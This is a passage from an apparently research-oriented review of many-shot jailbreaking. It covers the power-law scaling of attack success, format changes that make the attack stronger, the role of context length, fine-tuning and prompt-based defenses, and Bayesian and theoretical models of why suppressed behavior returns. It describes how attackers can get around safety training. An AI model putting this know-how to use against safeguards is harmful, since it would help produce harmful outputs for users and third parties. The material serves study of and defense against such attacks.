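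Kim and colleagues found no such advantage for variety, as examples on many subjects did not consistently beat examples on a single subject, such as crime or cybersecurity. They suggest that the difference may come from the examples, since they took theirs from public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. The tests also differed. Because Kim and colleagues used one fixed set of 50 harmful requests and did not remove the subject of each request from the examples, their result provides little evidence on whether varied examples carry over to a subject that the prompt never mentions.

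### Changes of format

A developer might try to block the attack by looking for prompts with many turns labelled "user" and "assistant". Anil and colleagues therefore tried three other formats on the insult questions. They swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer".

On a log-log graph, these changes moved the line's intercept substantially but left its slope about the same. If anything, the new formats made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had contained nothing like them. In the invented model above, lowering $C$ from 8 to 6 would let an attacker reach a 61% success rate with 144 shots instead of 256.

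To study how Claude handles unfamiliar labels, the researchers also averaged its activations at the user label and at the assistant label over 1,000 ordinary conversations and took the difference, a method similar to one used to find directions for character traits. Then they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at "orange" moved toward the assistant end of this direction and those at "banana" toward the user end. This happened even when the conversation unexpectedly began with an assistant message. The model can apparently work out who is speaking from the content of the turns, which would explain why new labels didn't change the slope much.

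*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), by contrast, reports that forcing the attacker to use fake labels instead of real ones made the slope significantly flatter on four datasets, and that additional fine-tuning flattened it further. Anil and colleagues tested their formats only on the insults, so the claim that format affects only the intercept may not hold for other models or other kinds of harm.

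### Harmless tasks and induction heads

If many-shot jailbreaking is a form of in-context learning, examples of harmless tasks should have a similar effect. Anil and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense reasoning. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers again fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. Anthropic therefore describes many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning. If this is right, preventing models from learning from harmful examples might also make them worse at learning from useful ones.

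The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The researchers ran the harmless tasks on Claude 2.0's base model and the attacks on Claude 2.0 itself. Different processes can also produce curves of the same shape.

Anil and colleagues offer a possible explanation involving induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier places in the text resembling the current one and copy forward what came next. If a first name appeared earlier followed by a surname, an induction head can help the model predict the surname when the first name appears again. In a many-shot prompt, a similar mechanism might find earlier questions that the assistant complied with and carry that pattern of compliance forward.

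To show that such a mechanism could produce a power law, they analyzed a toy model with three stages. Early layers condense each example into a list of numbers at its last token. One attention head then averages these lists and passes the result to the final question. The remaining layers produce the answer, using no information from the examples except that average.

As the number of examples grows, the average settles toward a fixed value. Its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the errors point in all directions, and to a first approximation their effects on the success rate cancel out. What remains depends on the square of the error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The expected success rate is therefore approximately

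$$P_n \approx P_\infty + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $P_\infty$ is the rate with unlimited examples and $c$ is a constant. Once there are enough examples for the approximation to hold, doubling their number halves the remaining distance to the limit. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and as long as $P_\infty$ is above zero, the negative log-likelihood follows one too.

A second proposed mechanism leads to the same result. An attention head usually gives some of its attention to a marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the task. Because there is only one such marker, its share of the attention falls approximately as $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, and the influence of the examples rises correspondingly.

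Both mechanisms give an exponent of 1, so the shape of the curve can't show which of them a real model uses, if it uses either. The toy model gives this exponent at any network size, while in the Claude 2.0 family larger models had larger exponents. A direct test would be to disable the relevant heads in a real model and see whether the slope flattened for both harmful and harmless examples. Anil and colleagues left testing their mechanisms to future work.

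## What safety training changes in the power law

Safety training could change the starting level $C$, the exponent $\alpha$ or the limit $K$ in the power law. Anil and colleagues measured the curve repeatedly during training to see which of these constants changed. If only $C$ changes, the attack still works but needs more examples.

### Why the slope matters more than the intercept

Suppose an attacker needs to bring the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer down to some level $L$. If $K$ is 0, setting $Cn^{-\alpha}$ equal to $L$ and solving for the number of shots gives

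$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If training doubles $C$, the attacker needs $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many shots. That is twice as many when $\alpha$ is 1, four times when it is 0.5, and sixteen times when it is 0.25.

The invented model with $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the harmful reply 61% of the time after 256 shots. If safety training doubles $C$ to 16, the probability after one shot falls from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 9 million. But an attacker can get back to 61% with 1,024 shots, only four times as many.

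Lowering the exponent has a much larger effect on long prompts. If $C$ stays at 8 and $\alpha$ falls to 0.1, 256 shots produce the harmful reply about 1% of the time, and reaching 61% would take about a trillion shots.

A higher $K$ could also stop the attack, because no prompt can bring the negative log-likelihood below $K$. Anil and colleagues conclude that an effective defense has to lower the slope or raise $K$ for harmful tasks. They saw no significant change in $K$ during the training they studied.

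### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues first examined general training on dialogues that included no many-shot attacks. They measured the negative log-likelihood of insulting answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and of answers to deception requests during reinforcement learning. In all three experiments the intercept rose during training, but the exponent did not fall. Later versions of the model were safer at any given number of shots, but adding shots still made the harmful answer more likely at about the same rate.

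The intercept could have risen simply because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer continuations, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. A model changed in this way gives a lower probability to most text it would not have written itself, harmful or not. Anil and colleagues ran separate experiments to rule this out as the main cause.

### Training against the attack

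General training might fail because it contains nothing like a many-shot prompt. Anil and colleagues therefore built a supervised dataset of many-shot attacks with up to ten shots, each followed by a harmless answer to the final question. They also included prompts with harmless examples and harmless answers. They then tested the model on attacks of up to 30 shots, whose examples gave harmful answers to either harmful or innocent requests. The intercept rose as training continued, but the exponent barely changed.

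"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports a reinforcement learning experiment on an early version of Claude Instant, a lighter model than Claude 2.0. Many-shot attacks of up to ten shots replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in the training mix. When an attack worked, the model wrote a harmful answer and the reward model penalized it. This training also raised the intercept but did not change the exponent. The result was qualitatively the same when attacks made up as much as half of the prompt mix.

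When the examples in the prompt showed harmless answers instead, the slope fell to zero with enough training. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned what such answers look like, so the examples added nothing. A flat line can therefore mean either that a model already behaves as the examples show or that the examples fail to make it do so. The height of the line distinguishes the two cases, because a behavior the model has already adopted has a low negative log-likelihood.

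During reinforcement learning, however, the harmless test answers became less likely overall. Anil and colleagues suggest that training had moved the model's style away from the fixed wording of those answers. The same shift could have made the harmful answers less likely, so part of the rise in their intercept may reflect a change of style rather than stronger avoidance of harm.

### Adding text to the prompt

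A developer who runs the model can also edit a prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two such edits on deception requests with 205 shots. The first, which Zeming Wei and colleagues had proposed alongside their in-context attack, adds examples of refusals to the start of the prompt. It reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. The second, which adds a written warning against jailbreaks before and after the user's text, reduced the rate to 2%. Shorter attacks showed a similar pattern.

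The warning worked far better than any of the training methods, but Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how it affected ordinary requests. A model given a warning before every long document might treat harmless ones as attacks. The warning protects only models that the developer hosts, because anyone running an open model can leave it out.

### From an unchanged slope to suppression

These results support the view that safety training suppresses harmful behavior without removing it. Training lowered the starting probability of a harmful answer, but examples worked about as well on the more heavily trained versions as on the earlier ones. If training had destroyed what a model needs to produce harmful answers, examples should have become less effective.

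This argument has a gap, because the exponent measures how fast a model learns from its prompt. That may be a general ability, since harmless tasks also follow power laws. If so, an unchanged exponent shows that safety training preserved in-context learning, which nobody had tried to remove. It is weak evidence about what the model knows about crime, because a model that learned the behavior entirely from the examples might have the same exponent.

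The case for suppression is stronger when the examples cannot have supplied the answer, as in Anil and colleagues' test with mismatched subjects. An unchanged exponent in that test would mean that, after training, examples could still draw out knowledge the model already had. The experiments on insults are weaker evidence because the examples demonstrated the behavior that the final question was meant to produce.

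### Whether a higher intercept is enough

An unchanged slope matters less in practice if the required prompt is too long for the model to accept. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts contained nearly 70,000 tokens for about 205 shots, or roughly 340 per shot. At that length, the invented model's 256 shots take about 87,000 tokens. Doubling $C$ twice raises the requirement to 4,096 shots, or 1.4 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold. If $\alpha$ were 0.25, a single doubling would have the same effect. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might suffice for models with a limited context.

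The researchers doubt that this protection will last, however, because an attacker can combine many-shot prompting with another jailbreak that lowers the intercept. With an exponent of 0.5, halving $C$ cuts the number of shots the attacker needs to a quarter. At the same exponent, the growth of context windows from about 4,000 tokens to a million would alone offset a nearly sixteenfold rise in $C$. Developers could shorten the window, but that would make the model less useful.

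Model size may make the problem worse. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so doubling $C$ would protect them less. Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of shots an attack needs by sixteen when the exponent is 0.25, but only by four when it is 0.5. This evidence comes from one family of models, and other jailbreaks do not follow the same trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarizes published findings and lists many-shot jailbreaking as worsening with scale, but it also lists a study that found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

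### Attempts to flatten the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had also worked on the Anthropic study, is the strongest challenge to the idea that training cannot change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks with harmless final answers, ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles. Half of the attacks used the model's real labels for the user and the assistant in the fake dialogue. The other half used invented labels, as an attacker would have to if the developer stripped out the real ones.

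The table shows their results for attacks with invented labels. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token each time the number of shots doubles, so a negative slope means that adding examples makes the harmful answer more likely.

| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
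| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning barely moved three of the four intercepts but flattened every slope, which is nearly the reverse of Anil and colleagues' result. On three test sets, the examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. The model's replies also improved. When the attacks used the real labels and 48 shots, a judge model rated 4% of the original model's replies to the insult questions as appropriate, compared with 100% after fine-tuning. On the first set of harmful requests, the figure rose from 56% to 98%.

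The invented labels accounted for less of the improvement on insults than on harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the slope for insults was −0.013 with either kind of label, so the two studies agree about the effect of format on insults.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the success of their fine-tuning to the invented labels in the training data, without which the model did not generalize beyond its training set. The two studies also differ in prompt length. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, and their training failed on attacks longer than those it had included. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48, so their model was never tested on an attack longer than those it had trained on.

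After fine-tuning, the slope on the first set of harmful requests was still slightly negative, and they estimate that jailbreaks would begin again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could use a 32,000-token prompt on those models.

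Fine-tuning did not seem to damage useful in-context learning, though Anil and colleagues had feared that a flatter slope might. When shown strings of ones and zeros labelled "even" or "odd", the model was as good at working out the rule as before. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.85 before, a difference within the margin of error. In paired comparisons, however, judge models preferred the original model's replies in ordinary long conversations. The even-or-odd test also resembles the number puzzles in the training data, so it is only modest evidence about in-context learning in general.

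Even a flat slope would not show that training had removed the harmful knowledge, because the model may have learned only to ignore examples of bad conduct. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that anyone with the weights of an open model can undo its safety training.

### A single refusal at the end

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, returned to adding text to the prompt, which takes less compute than retraining the model. Their defense appends one fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the attacker's final question. It cut the attack's success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. Two methods that retrain the model left the rate for Llama at 25% and 28%.

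Most of the effect depended on the refusal's position. The same exchange reduced Llama's rate only to 58.0% at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. This may explain Anil and colleagues' results, since their examples of refusals came before the attack and their warning came both before and after it.

Chen and colleagues justify the method by comparing examples in a prompt to fine-tuning. They recorded the network's activations for one harmful request after different numbers of harmful examples. After one example, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests, and after sixteen they resembled those for harmless ones. To explain this, they approximate the shift in the activation $Z$ for a request $x$ as

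$$\Delta Z \approx -\eta\, J\,\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $g_i$ is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly increase the training loss on example $i$, $J$ describes how the activation responds to a change in the weights, and $\eta$ is a step size. The result is the shift that one small step of training on all the examples would cause. Because the formula averages over the examples, however, the shift settles to a fixed value as similar examples accumulate. Unless $\eta$ grows with $N$, the formula doesn't explain why longer attacks push the activations further. The defense may work for a simpler reason, such as the influence of the most recent text on the model's next answer.

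With the defense in place, the success rate stayed at or below 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen between 32 and 256 shots. Chen and colleagues counted successful attacks and did not fit a power law, so a very high intercept could also explain these low rates. The undefended rates are uncertain too. In the main results, they are 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen at 32 shots, but in the test of longer prompts, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 shots and Qwen rises from 22.0% to 39.5% by 256. The defense did little harm in other respects. Llama refused 9.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 9.0% before, and its average score on general tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6.

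### Frontier models in 2026

Larger commercial models resist plain many-shot prompts much better than small open ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests with no added defense, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both old models by 2026. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found that plain examples of harmful answers had no effect on GPT-5.4, but the same content in another form did.

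The companies' own reports describe broader improvements. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", and credits new training techniques. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though those tests are not specific to many-shot attacks. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, and that safety instructions in the system prompt on its chat website improved how the model handled harmful requests. Those instructions resemble the written warning in Anil and colleagues' experiment.

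Companies also use safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. OpenAI, for example, adds classifiers that look for misuse while the system runs, and it searches for abuse afterwards. A many-shot prompt might therefore still work on the model but fail on the product. Only the result on the model is relevant to whether a behavior has been suppressed.

None of these reports gives the exponent for a frontier model, so the improvements could come from a higher intercept, a flatter slope or both. Outside researchers often cannot tell which, because measuring the slope requires the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google's models out of their 2024 comparison because Google did not make them available.

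## Examples as evidence about which character is speaking

The power law describes how quickly examples make a harmful answer more likely, and the persona selection model suggests why. In this account, a language model assigns some probability to each character who might be speaking, and each example in the prompt shifts probability toward the characters most likely to have written it. Researchers have expressed this idea in formulas and fitted them to real models. The formulas matter to the debate over suppression because they separate how likely a harmful character is at the start from how well the model knows that character's behavior.

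### Updating between two characters

Suppose a model allows for only two characters, one who complies with harmful requests and one who usually refuses. Before the model reads any examples, the compliant character has a prior weight of $\rho$ and the refusing character has $1-\rho$. An example of harmful compliance has probability $p$ under the compliant character and a lower probability $q$ under the refusing one.

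Bayes' rule multiplies each character's weight by the probability which that character gives to the example, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The rescaling affects both characters equally, so it drops out of the ratio between them. After $n$ examples, the odds in favor of the compliant character are

$$\text{odds}(n) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^n$$

and taking logarithms gives

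$$\log \text{odds}(n) = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + n\log\frac{p}{q}$$

The prior sets the starting odds of the compliant character, and each example multiplies them by the same factor. If each example is twice as likely under that character as under the alternative, the odds double each time. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the compliant character becomes more likely than not at the fourteenth example, because 2 to the power of 13 is 8,192 and 2 to the power of 14 is 16,384. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, this happens at the twenty-seventh. The table gives the posterior, which is the compliant character's weight after the examples.

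| Examples | Prior of 1 in 10,000 | Prior of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.001% |
| 14 | 62% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |
| 27 | nearly 100% | 57% |

The compliant character's weight follows an S-shaped curve as examples are added. In the first column, the first five examples make that character 32 times as likely but leave its weight below 1%, and the next fifteen raise it to 99%.

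A ratio of 2 is small for two characters this different. Someone who refuses harmful requests would hardly ever write a harmful answer, so an ideal reasoner should need only one or two examples. Real models need many more, so each example counts for much less than its content justifies.

The update also explains why the subject of the examples might matter. Suppose a third character complies with requests for discriminatory content, refuses everything else, and has ten times the prior probability of the character who complies with everything. Examples about discrimination are equally likely under both characters, so they never change that ratio, and the probability of the character who complies with everything can't rise above 1 in 11, or 9%. An example on another subject would raise that limit, because the third character would have refused. This may be why Anil and colleagues got no deceptive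 answers from examples about discrimination alone.

The simple update clearly fails to account for where a refusal appears in the prompt. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so position should make no difference, but the single refusal that Chen and colleagues added stopped far more attacks at the end of the prompt than at the start. The update can explain why one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples, since a compliant character would almost never refuse.

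### What a lower prior costs an attacker

In the worked example, if the compliant character is made 10,000 times less likely, the attacker needs only 13 more examples. To compare this with the power law, suppose that only the compliant character would give the harmful reply to the final question. With no examples, the probability of that reply is then the prior, so its negative log-likelihood is 9.2 for a prior of 1 in 10,000 and 18.4 for 1 in 100 million. Squaring the prior therefore doubles the starting value, much as doubling $C$ does in the power law.

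Under the Bayesian update, this doubles the number of examples the attacker needs. Under the power law, it multiplies the number by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is more than two for any exponent $\alpha$ below 1. So if each example carries a fixed amount of evidence, lowering the prior protects a model less than the power law suggests.

The curves also have different shapes. In the Bayesian example, the negative log-likelihood falls by about 0.69 per example until the odds are near even, and then roughly halves with each further example. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, it halves only when the number of examples quadruples. On log-log axes, the Bayesian curve is almost flat at first and then drops more and more steeply, whereas Anil and colleagues found nearly straight lines. Their measurements therefore count against the assumption that each example adds a fixed amount of evidence.

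### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, built a version of the update that they could fit to a real model's probabilities. They write about tasks instead of characters, but the arithmetic is the same. In the two-task case, the expected probability of the next example after $n$ examples is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{\kappa n+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{\kappa n+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{\kappa n} + \rho^- (P^-)^{\kappa n}}$$

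Here $\rho^+$ is the prior of the task that produced the examples, and $\rho^-$ is the prior of the alternative. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of such an example under each task. The formula averages $P^+$ and $P^-$, weighting each by how plausible its task is after $n$ examples.

The remaining constant, $\kappa$, is the efficiency coefficient, which allows an example to count for more or less than one full update. (Arora and colleagues call it $K$, but it is unrelated to the $K$ in the power law.) If $\kappa$ is 0.1, ten examples count as one full update, and the attacker in the worked example needs 133 examples instead of 14. Examples may contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are, so there is no reason to expect $\kappa$ to be exactly 1.

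With no examples, the formula gives the average under the priors. As examples are added, it approaches $P^+$, however small the prior was. Safety training that lowers $\rho^+$ means that more examples are needed to produce the harmful behavior, but it doesn't lower the behavior's eventual probability. If training lowers $P^+$, the model has become worse at predicting what the task produces, and the eventual probability falls too. That would be a sign of removal, whereas a change in the prior alone is consistent with suppression.

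The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and identical. This is a strong simplification, but a power law fitted to average behavior also ignores differences between examples.

### Small models with known priors

Nobody knows the true prior over characters in a commercial model, so Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small networks they trained themselves. The training data came in equal parts from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols depending on the state. Each prompt contained short strings from one of these sources, and the researchers measured the probability the network gave to the correct last symbol of each string.

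The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. The efficiency coefficient generally rose with string length, which makes sense because a longer string gives more evidence about its source. Both results support the view that the constants are not just arbitrary numbers that make a curve fit.

Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on text from only one source, in amounts ranging from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data. Past a certain amount, which was greater for larger networks, the prior shifted abruptly to that source. Light fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the networks' knowledge of the other sources intact, so examples could still bring those sources back. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the networks gave to correct strings from the other sources.

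They also trained the original networks with DPO, pairing a preferred string from the favored source with a rejected string from one of the others. This affected the networks' knowledge of every source, including the favored one. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two strings' probabilities, and the gap can widen while both probabilities fall. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that a single multiplier described much of what DPO did to persona effects in larger models. The toy networks had only five sources and nothing resembling a user's request, so the larger models are probably the better guide to real personas.

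The law fitted the data less well after this training. Its average error, relative to the average probability, was about 3% for the pretrained networks, 7% after fine-tuning and 9% after DPO. Other formulas got worse by similar amounts. The constants fitted after heavy training are therefore less reliable than those from the pretrained networks.

### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues fitted the law to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered common sense, logical reasoning, three unpleasant personality traits and harmful requests from HarmBench. For the harmful requests, they measured only the probability of the opening words of a compliant answer. They then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior on all the unsafe behaviors, but the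 posterior still rose as examples were added until it levelled off, so enough examples could overcome the lower prior.

Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior but not knowledge of the tasks, perhaps because it uses much less computation than pretraining. Their fitted constants don't neatly match this conclusion. The table gives the efficiency coefficient and $P^+$ for the two versions. For the personality traits, $P^+$ has two values, one for answers that show the trait and one for answers that don't.

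| Test set | Efficiency, base | Efficiency, tuned | $P^+$, base | $P^+$, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

On harmful requests, $P^+$ fell by more than half. Tuning may have lowered the ceiling as well as the prior, or the tuned model may prefer to begin compliant answers with other words, since the measurement covered only one fixed opening. On the personality questions, $P^+$ rose, perhaps because tuning teaches a model to answer yes-or-no questions cleanly. The efficiency coefficients also changed by a factor of two to four, but learning speed depends on $P^-$ too, so a lower coefficient doesn't necessarily mean slower learning. The data are stronger evidence that examples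 can still overcome the lower prior than that tuning changed only the prior.

The law also fit harmful requests poorly in most models. The typical error was 19% of the average probability in Llama 3.1 8B, but 81% in Llama 3.2 3B and 121% in Gemma 2B. On the three personality tests, the typical error was at most 11% in all seven models.

The Bayesian law's good fit does not show that a model reasons in a Bayesian way. Averaged over the seven models, the error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over everything on the web may be beyond current models.

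The Bayesian law did seem to predict better than the power law in one test. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the toy networks' curves, the Bayesian law predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law. But when they used the first 10%, the power law did slightly better on average. The Bayesian law's advantage also depended on how the researchers simplified it, since a version with more adjustable constants had an error of 18.2% in the 5% test.

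### The claim that a long enough prompt always works

If a lower prior only delays the harmful character, some long enough prompt should still bring it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem of this kind from four premises in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*.

1. Every sentence has a score for the behavior in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's behavior is the average score of the next sentence it would write.
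2. The model's probabilities are a mixture of a bad component and a good one, with a weight $w$ above zero on the bad component:

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

3. The components remain distinguishable. However long the text so far, the next sentence sampled from the bad component is on average more likely under that component than under the good one, by at least $\beta$ in the logarithm of the ratio.
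4. The bad component remains bad. Its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.

The mixture applies to whole sequences of text, so a prompt changes the effective weights of the components. The attacker writes the prompt by sampling sentences from the bad component. By the third premise, the log ratio between the components grows on average by at least $\beta$ per sentence. At least one prompt must do as well as the average, so a prompt exists that reaches this total. Once it is large enough, almost all the weight is on the bad component, and the model behaves as that component would. For any small margin $\epsilon$, the average score falls below $\gamma + \epsilon$ after a prompt of

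$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. The first term is the two-character update again. With $w$ at 1 in 10,000, a doubling of the odds per sentence and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 19 sentences. This is more than the 14 in the worked example because the theorem requires the bad component to take over almost completely, not just to reach even odds.

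The length of the prompt needed to bring back a behavior grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, so training that makes the behavior much rarer adds few sentences to that prompt. Wolf and colleagues conclude that any training that makes a behavior rare without removing it leaves the model open to attack, though they note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect it.

Safety training can even shorten the prompt needed to bring out a behavior if it separates the components more sharply. Suppose training lowers $w$ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, but each sentence now multiplies the odds by eight instead of two. The behavior becomes 10,000 times rarer on ordinary requests, but the required prompt shrinks from 19 sentences to 11. The required length falls whenever $\beta$ grows by a larger factor than the sum in brackets.

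Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF has this effect. Their estimate of $\beta$ was five times larger for an RLHF-trained Llama model than for its pretrained counterpart on both behaviors they tested, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. The estimates are indirect because nobody can extract the two components from a real model.

### How far the theorem reaches

Assuming a mixture is a weak premise, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The third and fourth premises are much stronger. A model might contain no component that stays bad after every possible prompt, including one in which a user explains why the behavior is wrong. For the theorem to apply, a cruel sentence has to belong to a way of writing that remains cruel and distinguishable as the text continues, so a tiny probability of writing such a sentence is not enough. The result also concerns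 only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long harmful answer.

In their main experiment, Wolf and colleagues approximated the bad component of Llama 2 13B chat with a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They gave the original model text sampled from the copy and measured how much the two models' predictions differed. The difference shrank toward zero within a few sentences, and the original model began to write disagreeable statements after about three sentences, roughly as their estimates had predicted. A default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

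The disagreeable text changed the chat model's behavior when its statements were separated by the markers that normally enclose a user's turn. With ordinary separators, the chat model resisted well enough that the researchers used it as the good component in another experiment. If the chat model contained the bad component in the way the theorem assumes, text with ordinary separators should eventually have worked too. The markers may have helped by making the text look like a real conversation, which the simple mixture doesn't take into account.

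Wolf and colleagues also extended the theorem to conversations. When an attacker tries to change a model's behavior over several turns, the model's early replies usually come from the good component, and each one adds evidence for it. Under their assumptions, the attacker must write enough additional text to cancel that evidence. This helps explain why the attacker in many-shot jailbreaking writes both sides of the conversation, so that no refusals appear in it.

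The evidence in each new sentence may also shrink as the prompt grows. The theorem still holds if this decline is gradual. If the evidence in sentence $n$ is at least $\beta / n^{\eta}$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the total still grows without limit, but more slowly. If the evidence fell as $\beta/n^2$, however, the total would never exceed about $1.6\beta$, and a sufficiently low prior could outweigh the evidence from a prompt of any length. How much longer a prompt must be to overcome a lower prior therefore depends on how quickly the evidence declines.

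### Examples and steering as two shifts of one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured this decline and combined it with activation steering. They call the weight that a model gives to a character its "belief" in that character. Examples add evidence for the character, while steering changes the prior by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. In their formula, both add to the log odds:

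$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + g\,n^{1-d}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ measures how much the model responds to it. The constant $b$ is the log prior odds, and $g$ sets how much evidence the examples provide. The discount $d$ sets how quickly the evidence from each additional example shrinks. If $d$ is 0, every example counts equally, as in the simple update. If $d$ is 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples.

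Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the character becomes more likely than not:

$$n^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{g}\right)^{1/(1-d)}$$

In the worked example, $g$ is the logarithm of 2. With a discount of 0.5 and no steering, a prior of 1 in 10,000 requires 177 examples instead of 14, and a prior of 1 in 100 million requires 707 instead of 27. Squaring the prior quadruples the number of examples, just as doubling $C$ does under a power law with an exponent of 0.5. A lower prior is therefore a much better defense when later examples count for less. But steering can undo much of this. If an edit to the activations raises the prior odds a hundredfold, the number of examples required falls from 177 to 45.

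Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with five sets of yes-or-no questions, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two nihilistic outlooks. They gave the model up to 128 examples and steered it at different strengths along directions computed as differences between average activations. Positive steering shifted the S-shaped curve toward fewer examples, and negative steering shifted it toward more. Near the point where the odds were even, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength could abruptly switch the model's answers.

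For steering strengths held out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. Its estimates of the crossover point correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the held-out data came from the same question sets and the same range of prompt lengths as the fitting data. The test is therefore better evidence that the formula can predict behavior at new steering strengths than that it can do so for much longer prompts.

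The evidence that the two effects add together is stronger than the evidence that one of them is a "prior". Any intervention that shifts the log odds by a constant would fit the formula equally well, whether or not anything in the network represents a prior. Still, the result gives a common scale for comparing methods that otherwise look unrelated. If it holds more widely, developers could measure the effect of safety training by the number of examples needed to cancel it, and attackers could measure the effect of editing a model's weights in the same way.

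The agreement has limits even in the small models tested. Very strong steering broke the pattern, as it did in Lu and colleagues' experiments with the Assistant Axis. Steering worked only at one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues also expected a steering direction computed from prompts with several examples to be stronger than one computed from a single question, but it was weaker, and they have no explanation. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual prompts, and it allows only a character and its opposite, while a real model can express many characters. Most tests asked for a yes or no, so they measure how examples change which character the model expresses, not whether it would give usable help with a crime.

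## Revival of latent behavior or new learning

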